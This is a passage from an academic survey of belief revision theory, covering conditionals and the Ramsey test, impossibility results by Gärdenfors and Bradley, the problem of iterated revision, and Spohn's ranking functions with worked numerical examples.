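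Lindström's truth condition follows Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's theories of conditionals. "If A, then B" is true at a world w when B is true at the A-worlds most similar to w. He adds that the speaker's belief state determines which worlds count as similar. A ⇒ₓ B is the proposition that the conditional expresses in belief state X. If A ⇒ₓ B is accepted in X, and every proposition accepted in X is also accepted in Y, then A ⇒ₓ B is accepted in Y. But for the Ramsey test to apply in Y, the agent must accept A ⇒ᵧ B, which may be a different proposition, so monotonicity does not follow.

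Lindström also proves that the principles are consistent on this reading. He assigns each belief state a system of Grove's spheres and uses the same spheres to measure similarity from every world the agent considers possible. A conditional is then true at all those worlds exactly when its consequent is true at all the most plausible worlds where its antecedent is true. This is the Ramsey test, and it holds alongside Success, Consistency, Preservation and Non-triviality, all stated for propositions.

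Unlike Levi, Lindström can interpret any nested conditional. To assess (A ⇒ B) ⇒ (C ⇒ D), the agent revises by whatever proposition A ⇒ B expresses in the agent's present state. Lindström counts this as an advantage, but acknowledges that the same words may express a different proposition after the revision, so Success can fail for conditionals. An agent could learn "if A, then B" and then not accept that sentence. The theory also makes testimony harder to explain, since a listener must know something about the speaker's beliefs to know what the speaker has claimed.

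### Separating expansion from revision

Neil Tennant, in *Belief-Revision, the Ramsey Test, Monotonicity, and the So-Called Impossibility Results*, argues that Gärdenfors's proof misuses monotonicity. An agent with belief set G only has to expand on learning "not both", while an agent with belief set K must revise, but Gärdenfors treats both changes as revisions. Tennant restricts monotonicity to genuine revisions and adjusts AGM slightly, so that every change of belief is exactly one of expansion, contraction or revision. The proof then fails, and he shows that the restricted principles are consistent.

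The restricted principles are consistent, but that does not make them a good theory of conditionals. Monotonicity follows from the Ramsey test, so restricting monotonicity means restricting the test to antecedents that the agent disbelieves. Ramsey's footnote, however, was about people who are in doubt about the antecedent. The obvious rule for such cases is that the agent accepts A ⇒ B when expanding by A yields B. If we add this rule, G contains "if not both, then rain", K inherits the conditional, and the contradiction returns.

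Restricted monotonicity also remains implausible. Suppose that the owner of Lindström's oak believes that no storm is coming, but that the oak would survive one. The owner then learns about the termites. The news is consistent with the owner's beliefs, so learning it is an expansion, which removes nothing, and the owner has to keep the conditional. The owner believes both before and after the news that no storm is coming, so every change in the example that involves the storm is a genuine revision. The owner should nevertheless give up the conditional.

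### Bradley's triviality results

Richard Bradley later proved two more impossibility results that do not use monotonicity, so Tennant's diagnosis does not cover them. Chandler examines both results, which also start from an agent who doesn't know which of three urns holds a prize.

One result combines Preservation for flat conditionals with a principle of commutativity. Commutativity implies that learning two sentences in turn has the same effect as learning them together, provided each is consistent with what came before. Suppose the agent learns "A or B" and then A. By Preservation, it keeps "if not A, then B". If it instead learns "A or C" and then A, it keeps "if not A, then C". By commutativity, both routes lead to the state the agent would reach by learning A alone, so that state contains both conditionals, which the agent cannot consistently hold together.

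Bradley responded by weakening Preservation. Chandler instead rejects commutativity for conditionals but accepts it for factual sentences. Someone who hears that the prize is in A or B, and then that it is in A, may reasonably go on thinking that if it is not in A after all, it is in B, while someone who first heard "A or C" may reasonably think otherwise. The weather table supports Chandler, because the three routes lead to the same factual beliefs but different conditional ones.

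Bradley's other result combines Preservation for nested conditionals with modus ponens. By the Ramsey test, the agent initially accepts "if A or B, then (if not A, then B)" and "if A or C, then (if not A, then C)". When it learns A, it keeps both by Preservation. Since A implies "A or B" and "A or C", the agent then accepts both "if not A, then B" and "if not A, then C" by modus ponens.

Rott's argument and an example of Chandler's both give a reason to blame Preservation here. Someone would conclude that their brother's watch could survive a diving holiday if they learned that it was a genuine Navy Seal model. They would still think so if they then learned that he bought it from a street vendor in Bangkok. So they accept "if it is genuine, then if it came from a street vendor, it will survive". They then see the watch, which looks genuine, and infer that it is. Learning that it came from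 a street vendor would now undermine that inference, and with it their confidence that the watch will survive. They have lost the nested conditional, although nothing they saw contradicted their beliefs.

An example by the philosopher Vann McGee also casts doubt on modus ponens. Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew this had reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe the conclusion, that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would.

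Bradley came to doubt modus ponens for nested conditionals, and Chandler works out when those who accept Import-Export can still use it. An agent that believes A and A ⇒ (B ⇒ C) may infer B ⇒ C if it would still believe A after learning B, or if it would accept B ⇒ C even after coming to disbelieve A. Neither condition holds in the election example. People expected a Republican to win only because they expected Reagan to win, so they would have given up that belief on learning that he had lost. They also would not have expected Anderson to win after learning that the Republicans had lost.

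Bradley's two results do not rule out Levi's or Lindström's proposals, because neither proposal requires an agent to keep every conditional sentence it accepts when it learns something consistent with its beliefs. The results do show that proposals that keep conditionals in belief sets under the ordinary postulates must give up further principles, beyond those in Gärdenfors's theorem.

### Factual belief sets and richer belief states

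None of these solutions has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in July 2026, lists Levi's proposal and rejecting the Ramsey test among the options. It concludes that nobody has yet constructed AGM-style operations that are generally accepted as adequate for conditional or modal sentences.

Most work on belief revision has nevertheless settled on a practical compromise in which the belief set contains only factual sentences and the AGM postulates apply to it. Conditional beliefs belong to the belief state Ψ, which also includes the plausibility order, and the Ramsey test determines them from that order. Chandler notes that Gärdenfors's "belief set" included conditionals, but the term now usually means only the factual part.

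In *Conditional Logics of Belief Change*, Friedman and Halpern define formal systems with three parts: a collection of belief states, a function that assigns each state a set of factual beliefs, and a function that maps a state and a factual sentence to the next state.

Friedman and Halpern use one language for the world and another for the agent's beliefs and how they would change. The agent learns only sentences in the first language, so a conditional in the second can contain another conditional only in its consequent. Friedman and Halpern say it is unclear how an agent could learn a fact about its own process of belief change. Their position is close to Levi's, but they object only to learning conditionals about how the agent's beliefs would change, whereas he seems to object to learning any modal sentence.

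The compromise avoids Gärdenfors's theorem because inclusion between belief sets now depends only on factual sentences. The weather agent's three routes to "rain and snow" lead to the same belief set but three different belief states. The AGM postulates for a single revision do not distinguish between these states.

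## Why AGM does not govern a sequence of revisions

An AGM revision starts from a belief set and a plausibility order but yields only a belief set, so the theory does not supply the order that the next revision needs.

*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) illustrates the gap with an agent called Sophia. She expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and she believes weather forecasts are never wrong. Of these three beliefs, she would give up the sunny Wednesday most readily and the reliability of forecasts least readily. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days, so she gives up the sunny Wednesday. On Tuesday the sun shines. Sophia must now conclude that she misheard the forecast, that forecasts are not always reliable, or both. Her original ranking does not help her choose, because it ranked the beliefs she held before Monday, when her beliefs ruled out such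 a forecast.

AGM does settle some sequences. Friedman and Halpern point out that if B is consistent with K∗A, then

(K∗A)∗B = K∗(A ∧ B).

When B is consistent with K∗A, KM2 makes (K∗A)∗B equal to K∗A with B added, and KM5 and KM6 make K∗(A∧B) equal to the same set. So the initial order determines all the later belief sets as long as each new sentence is consistent with the agent's beliefs at that point. It no longer does so when a later sentence contradicts the result of an earlier revision, as the sunshine did for Sophia.

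The size of the gap depends on what kind of function ∗ is. If ∗ takes any belief set and any sentence, one rule covers every revision the agent makes. If ∗ is defined for a single belief set and takes only a sentence, the agent needs a new rule after each revision. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, examines both possibilities and finds neither satisfactory.

### One rule for every belief set

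Repeated revision looks easy with a single rule, because the agent can apply ∗ to K and A and then reuse it on K∗A and B. Katsuno and Mendelzon's stronger version of KM4 implies such a rule, since it makes the result depend only on the belief set and the input. Rott gives some initial support for using a single rule. Someone's beliefs today may depend on which newspaper articles they read this morning, but their preferences among beliefs are likely to last longer.

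If a single revision function applies to every belief set, agents with the same beliefs must respond to news in the same way, however they came by those beliefs. Sven Ove Hansson gives an example against this requirement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Each pair of beliefs implies the other, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Both reactions are reasonable, but a single function cannot return different results for the same belief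 set and the same sentence.

A defender of AGM could give Abe and Bob separate revision rules, but the example also works for one person with two possible pasts. Someone who hears about the party and then, separately, about Smith's intentions is in Abe's position. If they had heard about the party and then that Smith always follows the party, they would be in Bob's. *Preferred History Semantics for Iterated Updates* varies only the order of the news, comparing an agent that learns A and then B with one that learns B and then A, before each learns that A and B are not both true. An agent that trusts recent reports more will keep B in the first case and A in the second. Rott recommends neither this policy nor its opposite, but thinks a theory of belief change should at least allow both.

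Confirming something an agent already believes can affect its later revisions. Friedman and Halpern describe an agent that believes p and q, and q more strongly. If it learned that they are not both true, it would give up p. If someone had first confirmed p, the agent might have come to believe p more strongly and given up q instead. But confirming p adds nothing to the belief set, so it can make no difference under a single rule whose result depends only on the belief set and the new information. Such a rule is also inconsistent with C2, one of four postulates for repeated revision proposed by the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl.

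A single rule is thus too strict about agents with the same beliefs. It is also too lax about how one belief set leads to the next. It attaches an order to K and an order to K∗A, but the postulates require no connection between the two. Hansson tried to create one by building all the revisions from the same materials, using the selection functions of the 1985 paper. To remove A from K, AGM considers the largest subsets of K that do not imply A, called remainders. A selection function picks the best of them, and the contracted set is the intersection of the chosen remainders.

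On the usual definition, a selection function cannot work for more than one belief set. When the sentence to be contracted is a tautology, there are no remainders, and the function must return the belief set K itself, so its output depends on the belief set. Hansson (2012), in *Global and Iterated Contraction and Revision*, explored uniform approaches, which use one selection function for all belief sets. According to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a small change to the definition removes this technical obstacle. But the construction adds no properties to the usual AGM postulates, so it places no new constraint on sequences of revisions.

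In terms of possible worlds, if K contains A, each remainder allows all the K-worlds and exactly one world where A is false. Any two remainders therefore have only the K-worlds in common, so a list of two or more remainders identifies the K it came from. A list with only one remainder leaves nothing to select. So the function's selections for one belief set can be independent of its selections for any other.

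A fixed plausibility order over all the worlds is a much stronger constraint. For each K, the agent moves the K-worlds to the top and leaves the others in their fixed order. Aravanis (2020), in *On uniform belief revision*, studies operators defined by a single order and cites as an advantage that they solve the problem of repeated revision without further information. However, when A contradicts K, the result depends only on A and the fixed order. Rott calls such methods "external" because the agent's present and past beliefs play no part in the revision. In Hansson's example, the agent's opinion about Smith after the party's change of mind would depend on an order the agent had before hearing anything about Smith.

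### A new rule after every revision

Rott argues that AGM theory is about the possible changes of one belief set. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson sometimes write ∗ as a function of two arguments, but they say almost nothing about how revisions of different belief sets should be related. On this interpretation Abe and Bob pose no problem, because each has his own revision rule. An agent that returns to an old belief set may also have acquired a new rule.

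The drawback is that the new rule can be unrelated to the old one. Suppose again that an agent sees an animal at a distance and believes it is a bird, with no view about its colour, but now also thinks that if the animal is not a bird, it is red. Someone then tells the agent again that the animal is a bird.

| Place in the order | Before | After hearing "it is a bird" again |
|---|---|---|
| First | red bird, non-red bird (tied) | red bird, non-red bird (tied) |
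| Second | red non-bird | non-red non-bird |
| Third | non-red non-bird | red non-bird |

The agent already believed the sentence, so by KM2 its belief set stays the same. AGM therefore requires the two bird-worlds to remain at the top but does not constrain the order of the other two, which may swap places, as in the table. The agent's conditional belief then changes from ¬bird ⇒ red to ¬bird ⇒ ¬red. If it later learns that the animal is not a bird, it will conclude that the animal is not red, although it has received no information about colour. Darwiche and Pearl used counterexamples to make the same general complaint, that AGM does not protect conditional beliefs.

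The number of rankings AGM permits grows quickly as sentences are added to the language. Adding "it sings" gives eight worlds. An agent that believes the animal is a red bird, and has no view about whether it sings, ranks two of these worlds at the top and the other six below. Those six can be ranked in 4,683 ways when ties are allowed, and AGM permits all of them after any revision that leaves the agent with these beliefs.

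The choice AGM leaves the agent in a single revision does not justify this, because that choice reflects which of its beliefs the agent holds more strongly. In the bird example, the agent's attitudes change even though nothing it has learned gives it a reason to change them.

### Full meet revision and forgetting

An agent can also lose its factual beliefs without breaking any AGM postulate, even if it follows the same rule throughout. Under full meet revision, for example, an agent that learns a sentence contradicting K keeps only that sentence and its consequences.

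Suppose an agent with no opinions learns that an animal is a bird, that it is red, that it sings and that it nests nearby. These are consistent, so the agent comes to believe all four. An expert then tells it that the animal is not a bird. The agent now believes only this and has forgotten the animal's colour, song and nest. It then accumulates beliefs until the next contradiction, when it loses them all again.

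The agent obeys all six postulates at every step. The rule also depends only on the belief set and the input, so it satisfies the stronger version of KM4, and neither interpretation of ∗ excludes it.

### Does AGM require minimal change?

Full meet revision is hard to reconcile with the common claim that AGM is a theory of minimal change. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott collects statements of this claim from Gärdenfors, Makinson, Darwiche and Pearl, and others, including a book chapter he wrote with Gärdenfors. He doesn't deny that KM2 fits the claim, but KM2 applies only when the new sentence is consistent with the agent's beliefs, and his criticism concerns sentences that contradict them.

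In that case even defining the smallest change is difficult. An obvious measure of how far a new belief set is from K is the set of sentences that belong to only one of the two. Rott proves that by this measure no candidate is ever closer to K than another. Suppose that K is consistent and contains ¬A, and that K′ and K″ are two different consistent belief sets containing A. One of them must contain a sentence that the other lacks, so let B be in K″ but not in K′.

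1. ¬A ∨ B is in K, because ¬A is. It is also in K″, because B is. It is not in K′, since together with A it would imply B. So K′ loses a belief that K″ keeps.
2. A ∧ B is in K″. It is not in K, which is consistent and contains ¬A, and it is not in K′, which lacks B. So K″ gains a belief that K′ does not.

Each candidate therefore differs from K in some way that the other does not. Suppose an agent believes that an animal is a red bird and learns that it is not a bird. Keeping the belief that it is red seems to be a smaller change than giving it up. But if the agent keeps it, it also gains a new belief, that the animal is a red non-bird, which it would not gain otherwise. If all the candidates are equally close to K, the agent may choose any of them or cautiously accept only what they have in common, which is full meet revision.

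Rott also shows that AGM agents do not always give up their least entrenched beliefs first, so this description of minimal change fails too. In the same example, suppose the worlds, from most to least plausible, are red bird, non-red bird, red non-bird and non-red non-bird. A belief is more entrenched the further down this order one must go to find a world where it is false. "It is red" is false at the second world, and "it is not red or it is a bird" is false only at the third. Together they imply that the animal is a bird, so when the agent learns that it is not, at least one of them must go. The most plausible non-bird world is the third, where the animal is red, so the agent keeps "it is red" and gives up the more entrenched belief.

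The best defence of minimal change relies on the representation theorem, which shows that every AGM agent moves to the most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true. That sounds like going no further than necessary. Rott replies that an ordering constructed to prove a theorem need not measure closeness in any ordinary sense, and that the theorem cannot supply a principle the postulates lack. Full meet revision supports this reply, because the agent selects the most plausible worlds, but from an ordering that ranks all worlds outside its beliefs equally.

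Another defence compares contractions instead of revisions. One contracted set can include another, so we can ask which keeps more. But Levi's method then adds A, and adding it to the larger set gives an agent more new beliefs as well as more of its old ones, which brings back the difficulty with the red non-bird. A third proposal is to minimise only the loss of true beliefs. Rott proves that an agent could achieve this only by taking a side on every question, including those on which it previously had no view.

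Rott is right about what the postulates require, but some writers use "minimal change" to mean more than that. Friedman and Halpern present the postulates as an attempt to capture minimal change, and observe that theories of belief change differ over what counts as minimal. Full meet revision shows that the attempt fails when new information contradicts the agent's beliefs.

### From belief sets to belief states

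The natural remedy is to make the output of a revision the same kind of object as its input, which Gärdenfors and Rott called the principle of categorial matching. Revision then maps belief states to belief states, rather than belief sets to belief sets, so that Ψ∗A has everything the agent needs to revise again. Darwiche and Pearl restated the AGM postulates in this way in 1997, and Friedman and Halpern did much the same in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. KM1, for example, now requires the belief set of Ψ∗A to contain A.

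The representation theorem carries over, except that each belief state has its own plausibility order, and two states with the same belief set may have different orders. Abe and Bob can now share all their factual beliefs and still be in different states, and an agent that hears p confirmed can change its state without changing its belief set.

The restated postulates protect conditional beliefs no better than the originals did because, as Jin and Thielscher note, they still constrain only the belief set that each revision produces. The two non-bird worlds may still swap places in the order when the agent hears "it is a bird" again, and full meet revision still satisfies every postulate. Restating the postulates makes it possible to state rules about how the order should change, but does not provide any.

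Theories of repeated revision differ on what a belief state is. Darwiche and Pearl required only that every state have a belief set, as *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) points out. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) treats states as abstract objects and assumes that each belief set belongs to infinitely many of them. Others represent a state by its plausibility order, and Rott identifies a state with a function from sequences of inputs to belief sets.

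Darwiche and Pearl's version of KM4 requires that revising equal belief states by equivalent sentences give equivalent results, but they never defined when two states are equal. Jin and Thielscher reworded the postulate to avoid the question. But the definition matters for sequences of revisions. If a belief state is only a plausibility order, two agents with the same order must respond in the same way to everything they learn from then on. If it also contains something else, such as a record of what the agent has learned, two agents with the same order may learn the same sentence and end up with different orders.

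## Ranking functions

A plausibility order contains too little information to govern a sequence of revisions. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached this conclusion in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) after trying two rules for changing an order when the agent learns a sentence A. One rule makes every A-world more plausible than every other world, and the other moves only the most plausible A-worlds to the top. Both leave the order otherwise unchanged.

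Spohn thought the first rule makes the agent too certain of A, since even the most far-fetched A-world becomes more plausible than every world where A is false. Under the second rule, the agent holds A so weakly that it can give A up as soon as one of its other new beliefs proves false. He concluded that no single degree of acceptance suits every case, so the input to a revision must include a number for how firmly the agent accepts the new sentence.

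The two rules also make it impossible to undo a revision. Suppose one agent believes an animal is a bird and has no view about its colour, while another believes it is a red bird and ranks "non-red bird" second. Both rank the two non-bird worlds last and tied. If both agents learn "it is red", either rule gives them the same order. If the report then turns out to be worthless, they cannot tell from that order which state to go back to. Spohn traced the problem to the lack of gaps in an order. When a revision empties a level, the levels below move up to fill it, and the distance between them and the levels above is lost. He therefore numbered the levels and allowed some to stay empty.

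### Ranks and firmness

A ranking function κ assigns each possible world a number 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is the degree to which the agent disbelieves it. At least one world must have rank 0, and the belief set consists of what holds in all the worlds with that rank. Spohn originally called these functions "ordinal conditional functions" because he also allowed infinite ordinals as ranks, which could represent beliefs that an agent would keep however much contrary evidence accumulated. He later adopted the name "ranking functions" from Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl.

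The rank of a sentence is the rank of the most plausible world where it is true:

κ(A) = the smallest κ(w) among the A-worlds.

Since some world has rank 0, at least one of κ(A) and κ(¬A) is 0. The agent believes A when κ(¬A) is greater than 0, and κ(¬A) measures how firmly. If κ(A) and κ(¬A) are both 0, the agent believes neither A nor ¬A.

Ranks also measure conditional beliefs. The conditional rank of B given A is

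κ(B | A) = κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A).

By the Ramsey test, the agent has the conditional belief A ⇒ B exactly when κ(¬B | A) is greater than 0, and this number measures how firm the belief is. The definition of conditional degrees can also be written as κ(A ∧ B) = κ(A) + κ(B | A). The economist G. L. S. Shackle had earlier proposed very similar "degrees of potential surprise", but he took the larger of the two numbers on the right instead of adding them. Spohn thinks the essential difference is that Shackle had no account of conditional degrees, and so could not say how the degrees should change.

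### Spohn's update

Suppose the agent comes to believe A with firmness n, where A is neither logically true nor logically false. The new rank of each world w is

- κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true at w;
- κ(w) − κ(¬A) + n, if A is false at w.

The ranks of the A-worlds all fall by the same amount, so that the most plausible of them has rank 0. The ranks of the other worlds all shift by the same amount, up or down, so that the most plausible of them has rank n.

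In the bird example, the agent initially believes with firmness 2 that the animal is a bird, and has no view about its colour. It then learns that the animal is red and, later, that it is not a bird.

| World | Start | After "red", firmness 1 | After "not a bird", firmness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-red bird | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red non-bird | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Non-red non-bird | 2 | 3 | 1 |

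At the start, "red" and "not red" both have rank 0, so the first update leaves the ranks of the red worlds unchanged and adds 1 to the others. Before the second update, "not a bird" has rank 2 and "bird" has rank 0, so the non-bird worlds drop by 2 and the bird worlds rise by 1. Only the red non-bird world then has rank 0, so the agent believes that the animal is red and not a bird. The most plausible non-red world has rank 1, so the agent believes "red" exactly as firmly as before the second update.

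The belief in "red" survives because the first update shifted every non-red world, including the non-bird world that the agent already disbelieved. This gave the agent a new conditional belief, ¬bird ⇒ red, with firmness 3 − 2 = 1. The rule that moves only the most plausible red world to the top would have left the two non-bird worlds tied, and the agent would have lost its belief about the colour.

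The update does not always preserve the belief that the animal is red. Suppose the agent initially thinks that if the animal is not a bird, it is not red, and ranks the red non-bird at 4 instead of 2. If it learns "red" with firmness 1, the red non-bird stays at 4 and the non-red non-bird rises to 3. On learning that the animal is not a bird, the agent will then conclude that it is not red. If it learns "red" with firmness 3, the non-red non-bird rises to 5 and the agent continues to believe that the animal is red. With firmness 2, the two worlds tie and the agent ends up with no view about the colour. In effect, the agent weighs its evidence about the colour against its old opinion about non-birds, which it could not do with a plausibility order alone.

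### Repeating, undoing and reordering updates

Updating a ranking function always produces another ranking function. No A-world has a rank below κ(A) and no other world has a rank below κ(¬A), so the subtractions never produce a negative number, and at least one A-world ends at 0. The agent can therefore apply the same rule again with the next sentence and its firmness.

An update also preserves the differences in rank among A-worlds and among ¬A-worlds, because it shifts all the worlds in each group by the same amount. This implies the first two Darwiche–Pearl postulates, C1 and C2, which require only that the order within each group stay the same. Spohn justifies the uniform shift by arguing that information about A alone gives the agent no grounds for changing its beliefs conditional on A or on ¬A.

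Because updating preserves the distances, the agent can reverse any update if it knows how firmly it believed or disbelieved A beforehand. If it finds out that the expert examined the wrong animal, it can update by "bird" with firmness 2, which is how firmly it believed "bird" before the expert spoke. The bird worlds drop from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1, and the non-bird worlds rise from 0 and 1 to 2 and 3, which restores the middle column of the table.

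For any n greater than 0, the worlds at rank 0 after a revision are the A-worlds that previously had the lowest rank. The new belief set therefore satisfies the AGM postulates and is the same for every such n, and the choice of n affects only later revisions. If n is 0, the agent ends up believing neither A nor ¬A, so the rule also covers contraction. If an agent with the ranks in the middle column gives up "bird", the non-bird worlds move from ranks 2 and 3 to 0 and 1, and the agent still believes that the animal is red.

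With ranks, the firmness of two reports, rather than their order, can also decide which belief the agent keeps. The agent with no opinion about rain in Uppsala or snow in Lund gives all four worlds rank 0. If it learns of the rain and the snow with firmness 1 each, in either order, "both" stays at 0, "rain only" and "snow only" go to 1, and "neither" goes to 2. If it then learns that the two reports are not both true, it will believe that exactly one is true, without favouring either. If it had learned of the rain with firmness 2 and the snow with firmness 1, it would keep its belief in the rain, whichever report came first. Spohn proves that the order of two updates makes no difference to the result whenever the agent initially leaves open that both sentences are true, that only the first is, and that only the second is.

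Order still matters when reports conflict, since an agent that hears "bird" and then "not a bird" ends up believing the second. The theory also allows an agent to trust recent news more, though the rule does not require it. Such an agent assigns later reports a higher firmness.

### The parallel with probability

Spohn modelled his update on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating probabilities. Ordinary conditionalization assumes that the agent becomes certain of A. Jeffrey's rule covers experiences that change A's probability to some value p without making A certain. The probability of each A-world becomes P(w | A) × p, and that of every other world becomes P(w | ¬A) × (1 − p). In both Spohn's and Jeffrey's rules, experience sets a new value for A, and the values conditional on A and on ¬A stay the same.

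*Belief Revision II* (2013) gives the general form of Spohn's rule, for experience that bears on several mutually exclusive possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on. If their new ranks are n₁, n₂ and so on, with the lowest at 0, the new rank of any B is the smallest of the sums κ(B | Eᵢ) + nᵢ. Jeffrey's rule has the same form, but it adds where Spohn's rule takes a minimum and multiplies where Spohn's rule adds. If the new probabilities are pᵢ, the new probability of B is the sum of the products P(B | Eᵢ) × pᵢ.

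This correspondence holds because ranks can be read as orders of magnitude of probabilities. Suppose ε is a tiny number and a world of rank n has a probability of roughly εⁿ. Multiplying two probabilities adds their exponents, and adding two probabilities gives roughly the one with the lower exponent. If ε is one in a thousand, a world of rank 2 has a probability of about one in a million and a world of rank 3 about one in a billion, so their sum is still about one in a million. Spohn makes the idea exact by letting ε be infinitesimal, that is, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996) build on this idea by reading if-then rules as statements about the order of magnitude of conditional probabilities. This lets rules differ in firmness and lets an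 agent retract conclusions as observations change.

Ranks differ from probabilities in how they treat conjunctions. A conjunction is false if any of its conjuncts is, so under a ranking function the agent believes it as firmly as the least firmly believed conjunct. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If belief were just high probability, the agent would believe of every ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. With ranks, an agent that believed of each ticket that it will lose would have to believe that no ticket wins. If it knows that one will win and treats all the tickets alike, it must suspend judgment about each of them.

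This keeps beliefs consistent but also means that small doubts never add up. An agent that believes a thousand unrelated sentences with firmness 1 also believes their conjunction with firmness 1. Ranking theory therefore cannot describe an author who believes every sentence in a long book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. Spohn compares probabilities to teams that compete by total weight, and ranks to a race in which each team does as well as its best member.

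### Evidence that adds up

In Spohn's rule, n is the firmness with which the agent believes A after the update, which need not match the strength of the new evidence. The two differ when the agent already believes A. If it believes A with firmness 3 and updates by A with firmness 1, the ranks of the worlds where A is false drop by 2, so the agent believes A less firmly than before.

Darwiche and Pearl's *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997) uses a simpler rule that avoids this. It lowers the rank of every A-world by κ(A), as Spohn's does, and raises the rank of every other world by 1. Jin and Thielscher generalise it in their reinforcement revision, which raises the other worlds by m, the strength of the new evidence. If the agent did not disbelieve A before, the new firmness is the old firmness plus m, so an agent that believed A with firmness 3 and hears it again with strength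 1 now believes it with firmness 4. Jin and Thielscher think this suits cases where several independent sources report the same thing.

All three rules agree whenever the agent does not already believe A, because κ(¬A) is then 0 and there is nothing to subtract from the worlds where A is false. They would all give the same columns in the bird table. When the agent does believe A, the choice of rule can affect its factual beliefs after the next revision. In this example, the agent believes with firmness 3 that the animal is red, and then hears "red" again.

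| World | Before | Spohn's update, firmness 1 | Reinforcement, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-red bird | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Red non-bird | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-red non-bird | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the agent now learns that the animal is not a bird. Under reinforcement, it will believe that the animal is red, as it would have without the second report. Under Spohn's update, it will believe that the animal is not red, because it heard "red" a second time. Spohn's update therefore violates C3 and also Independence, the postulate that an agent who learns A and then B should still believe A unless learning B alone would have made it disbelieve A.

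Spohn anticipated this case and denied that the agent learns A in it. He wrote that an agent whose firmness in A drops from 3 to 1 must have received some reason against A, and that the rule correctly describes the result. On this view, an agent that hears A confirmed should update to a firmness above 3. Reinforcement is then a special case of Spohn's rule, in which n equals the old firmness κ(¬A) plus m. The dispute is therefore about what the input number should represent. Jin and Thielscher's choice is easier to apply because a report can have the same strength whatever the agent believed beforehand, whereas under Spohn's rule the same report requires a different n depending on the agent's prior state.

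However, reinforcement adds up evidence only on one side. Suppose an agent with no opinion hears from three independent witnesses that the animal is a bird, each with strength 1, so that it believes "bird" with firmness 3. A fourth witness, no more reliable than the others, says that it is not a bird. The non-bird worlds drop by 3 and the bird worlds rise by 1, so the agent now believes the fourth witness. If the fourth witness had spoken first, the agent would have ended up believing "bird" with firmness 3. This happens because Success requires the agent to believe any sentence it revises by. Spohn's update can handle the fourth report more sensibly, as a reason to lower the firmness of "bird" from 3 to 2, but then the agent has not revised by "not a bird".

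### What fixes the numbers?

A critic can still ask what it means to believe something with firmness 2. An agent may know which of two beliefs it would give up first, which gives an order, but it is harder to see what could make one belief twice as firm as another. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, concedes that ranks "look arbitrary and seem to lack intuitive access", unlike subjective probabilities. He compares the problem to the one economists faced with utility. They accepted numerical utilities only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to recover them from a person's preferences.

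*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) offers a similar result for ranks. It uses contraction because revision yields a different ranking function for each choice of n, while giving up a belief always means setting its firmness to 0. A ranking function by itself therefore determines what the agent would believe after giving up any series of beliefs, one after another.

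Such a series can reveal more than an order, for example when two agents have the same plausibility order but different ranks.

| World | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 |
| Non-red bird | 1 | 1 |
| Red non-bird | 2 | 2 |
| Non-red non-bird | 3 | 4 |

Both agents give up "bird", which lowers the non-bird worlds by 2, and then "red", which lowers the non-red worlds by 1. The first agent now has all four worlds at 0 and no opinion about the animal. The second started with the non-red non-bird at 4 instead of 3, so it still has that world at 1 and believes that the animal is a bird or red.

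Hild and Spohn turn this into a general method. A single contraction shows which of two sentences the agent disbelieves more. If the agent gives up "neither A nor B", it stops disbelieving A exactly when κ(A) is no greater than κ(B). Series of contractions then show which of two differences in rank is larger. Given enough of these comparisons, a standard theorem about measuring differences determines the ranks up to multiplication by a positive constant. The unit is arbitrary because doubling every rank never changes the outcome of a contraction. "Firmness 2" therefore means nothing on its own and cannot be compared with another agent's firmness 2, but it is meaningful to say that an agent believes one sentence twice as firmly as another.

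The method works only if the agent's contractions follow certain laws, which Spohn lists. For example, giving up a sentence the agent does not believe must change nothing, including how the agent would respond to later contractions. If two sentences logically exclude each other and the agent disbelieves both, the order in which it gives up these disbeliefs must not matter. Spohn finds the laws convincing but admits that ranking theory has shaped his intuitions. Someone who rejects one of the laws has no reason to think that an agent's contractions reveal ranks.

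The result also requires a large stock of sentences. For every sentence with a finite rank, there must be at least six mutually exclusive sentences with that same rank, and the agent's rank differences must come in enough sizes to compare. The four-world example has far too few sentences. If the second agent's last rank were 5 instead of 4, no series of contractions within this language would reveal the difference. Contractions that pair the non-red non-bird with the other disbelieved worlds can lower its rank by at most 3 before those worlds reach 0, so it stays disbelieved in both cases until the agent gives up "bird or red" itself. Contractions could distinguish 4 from 5 only if the agent had further beliefs to compare them with.

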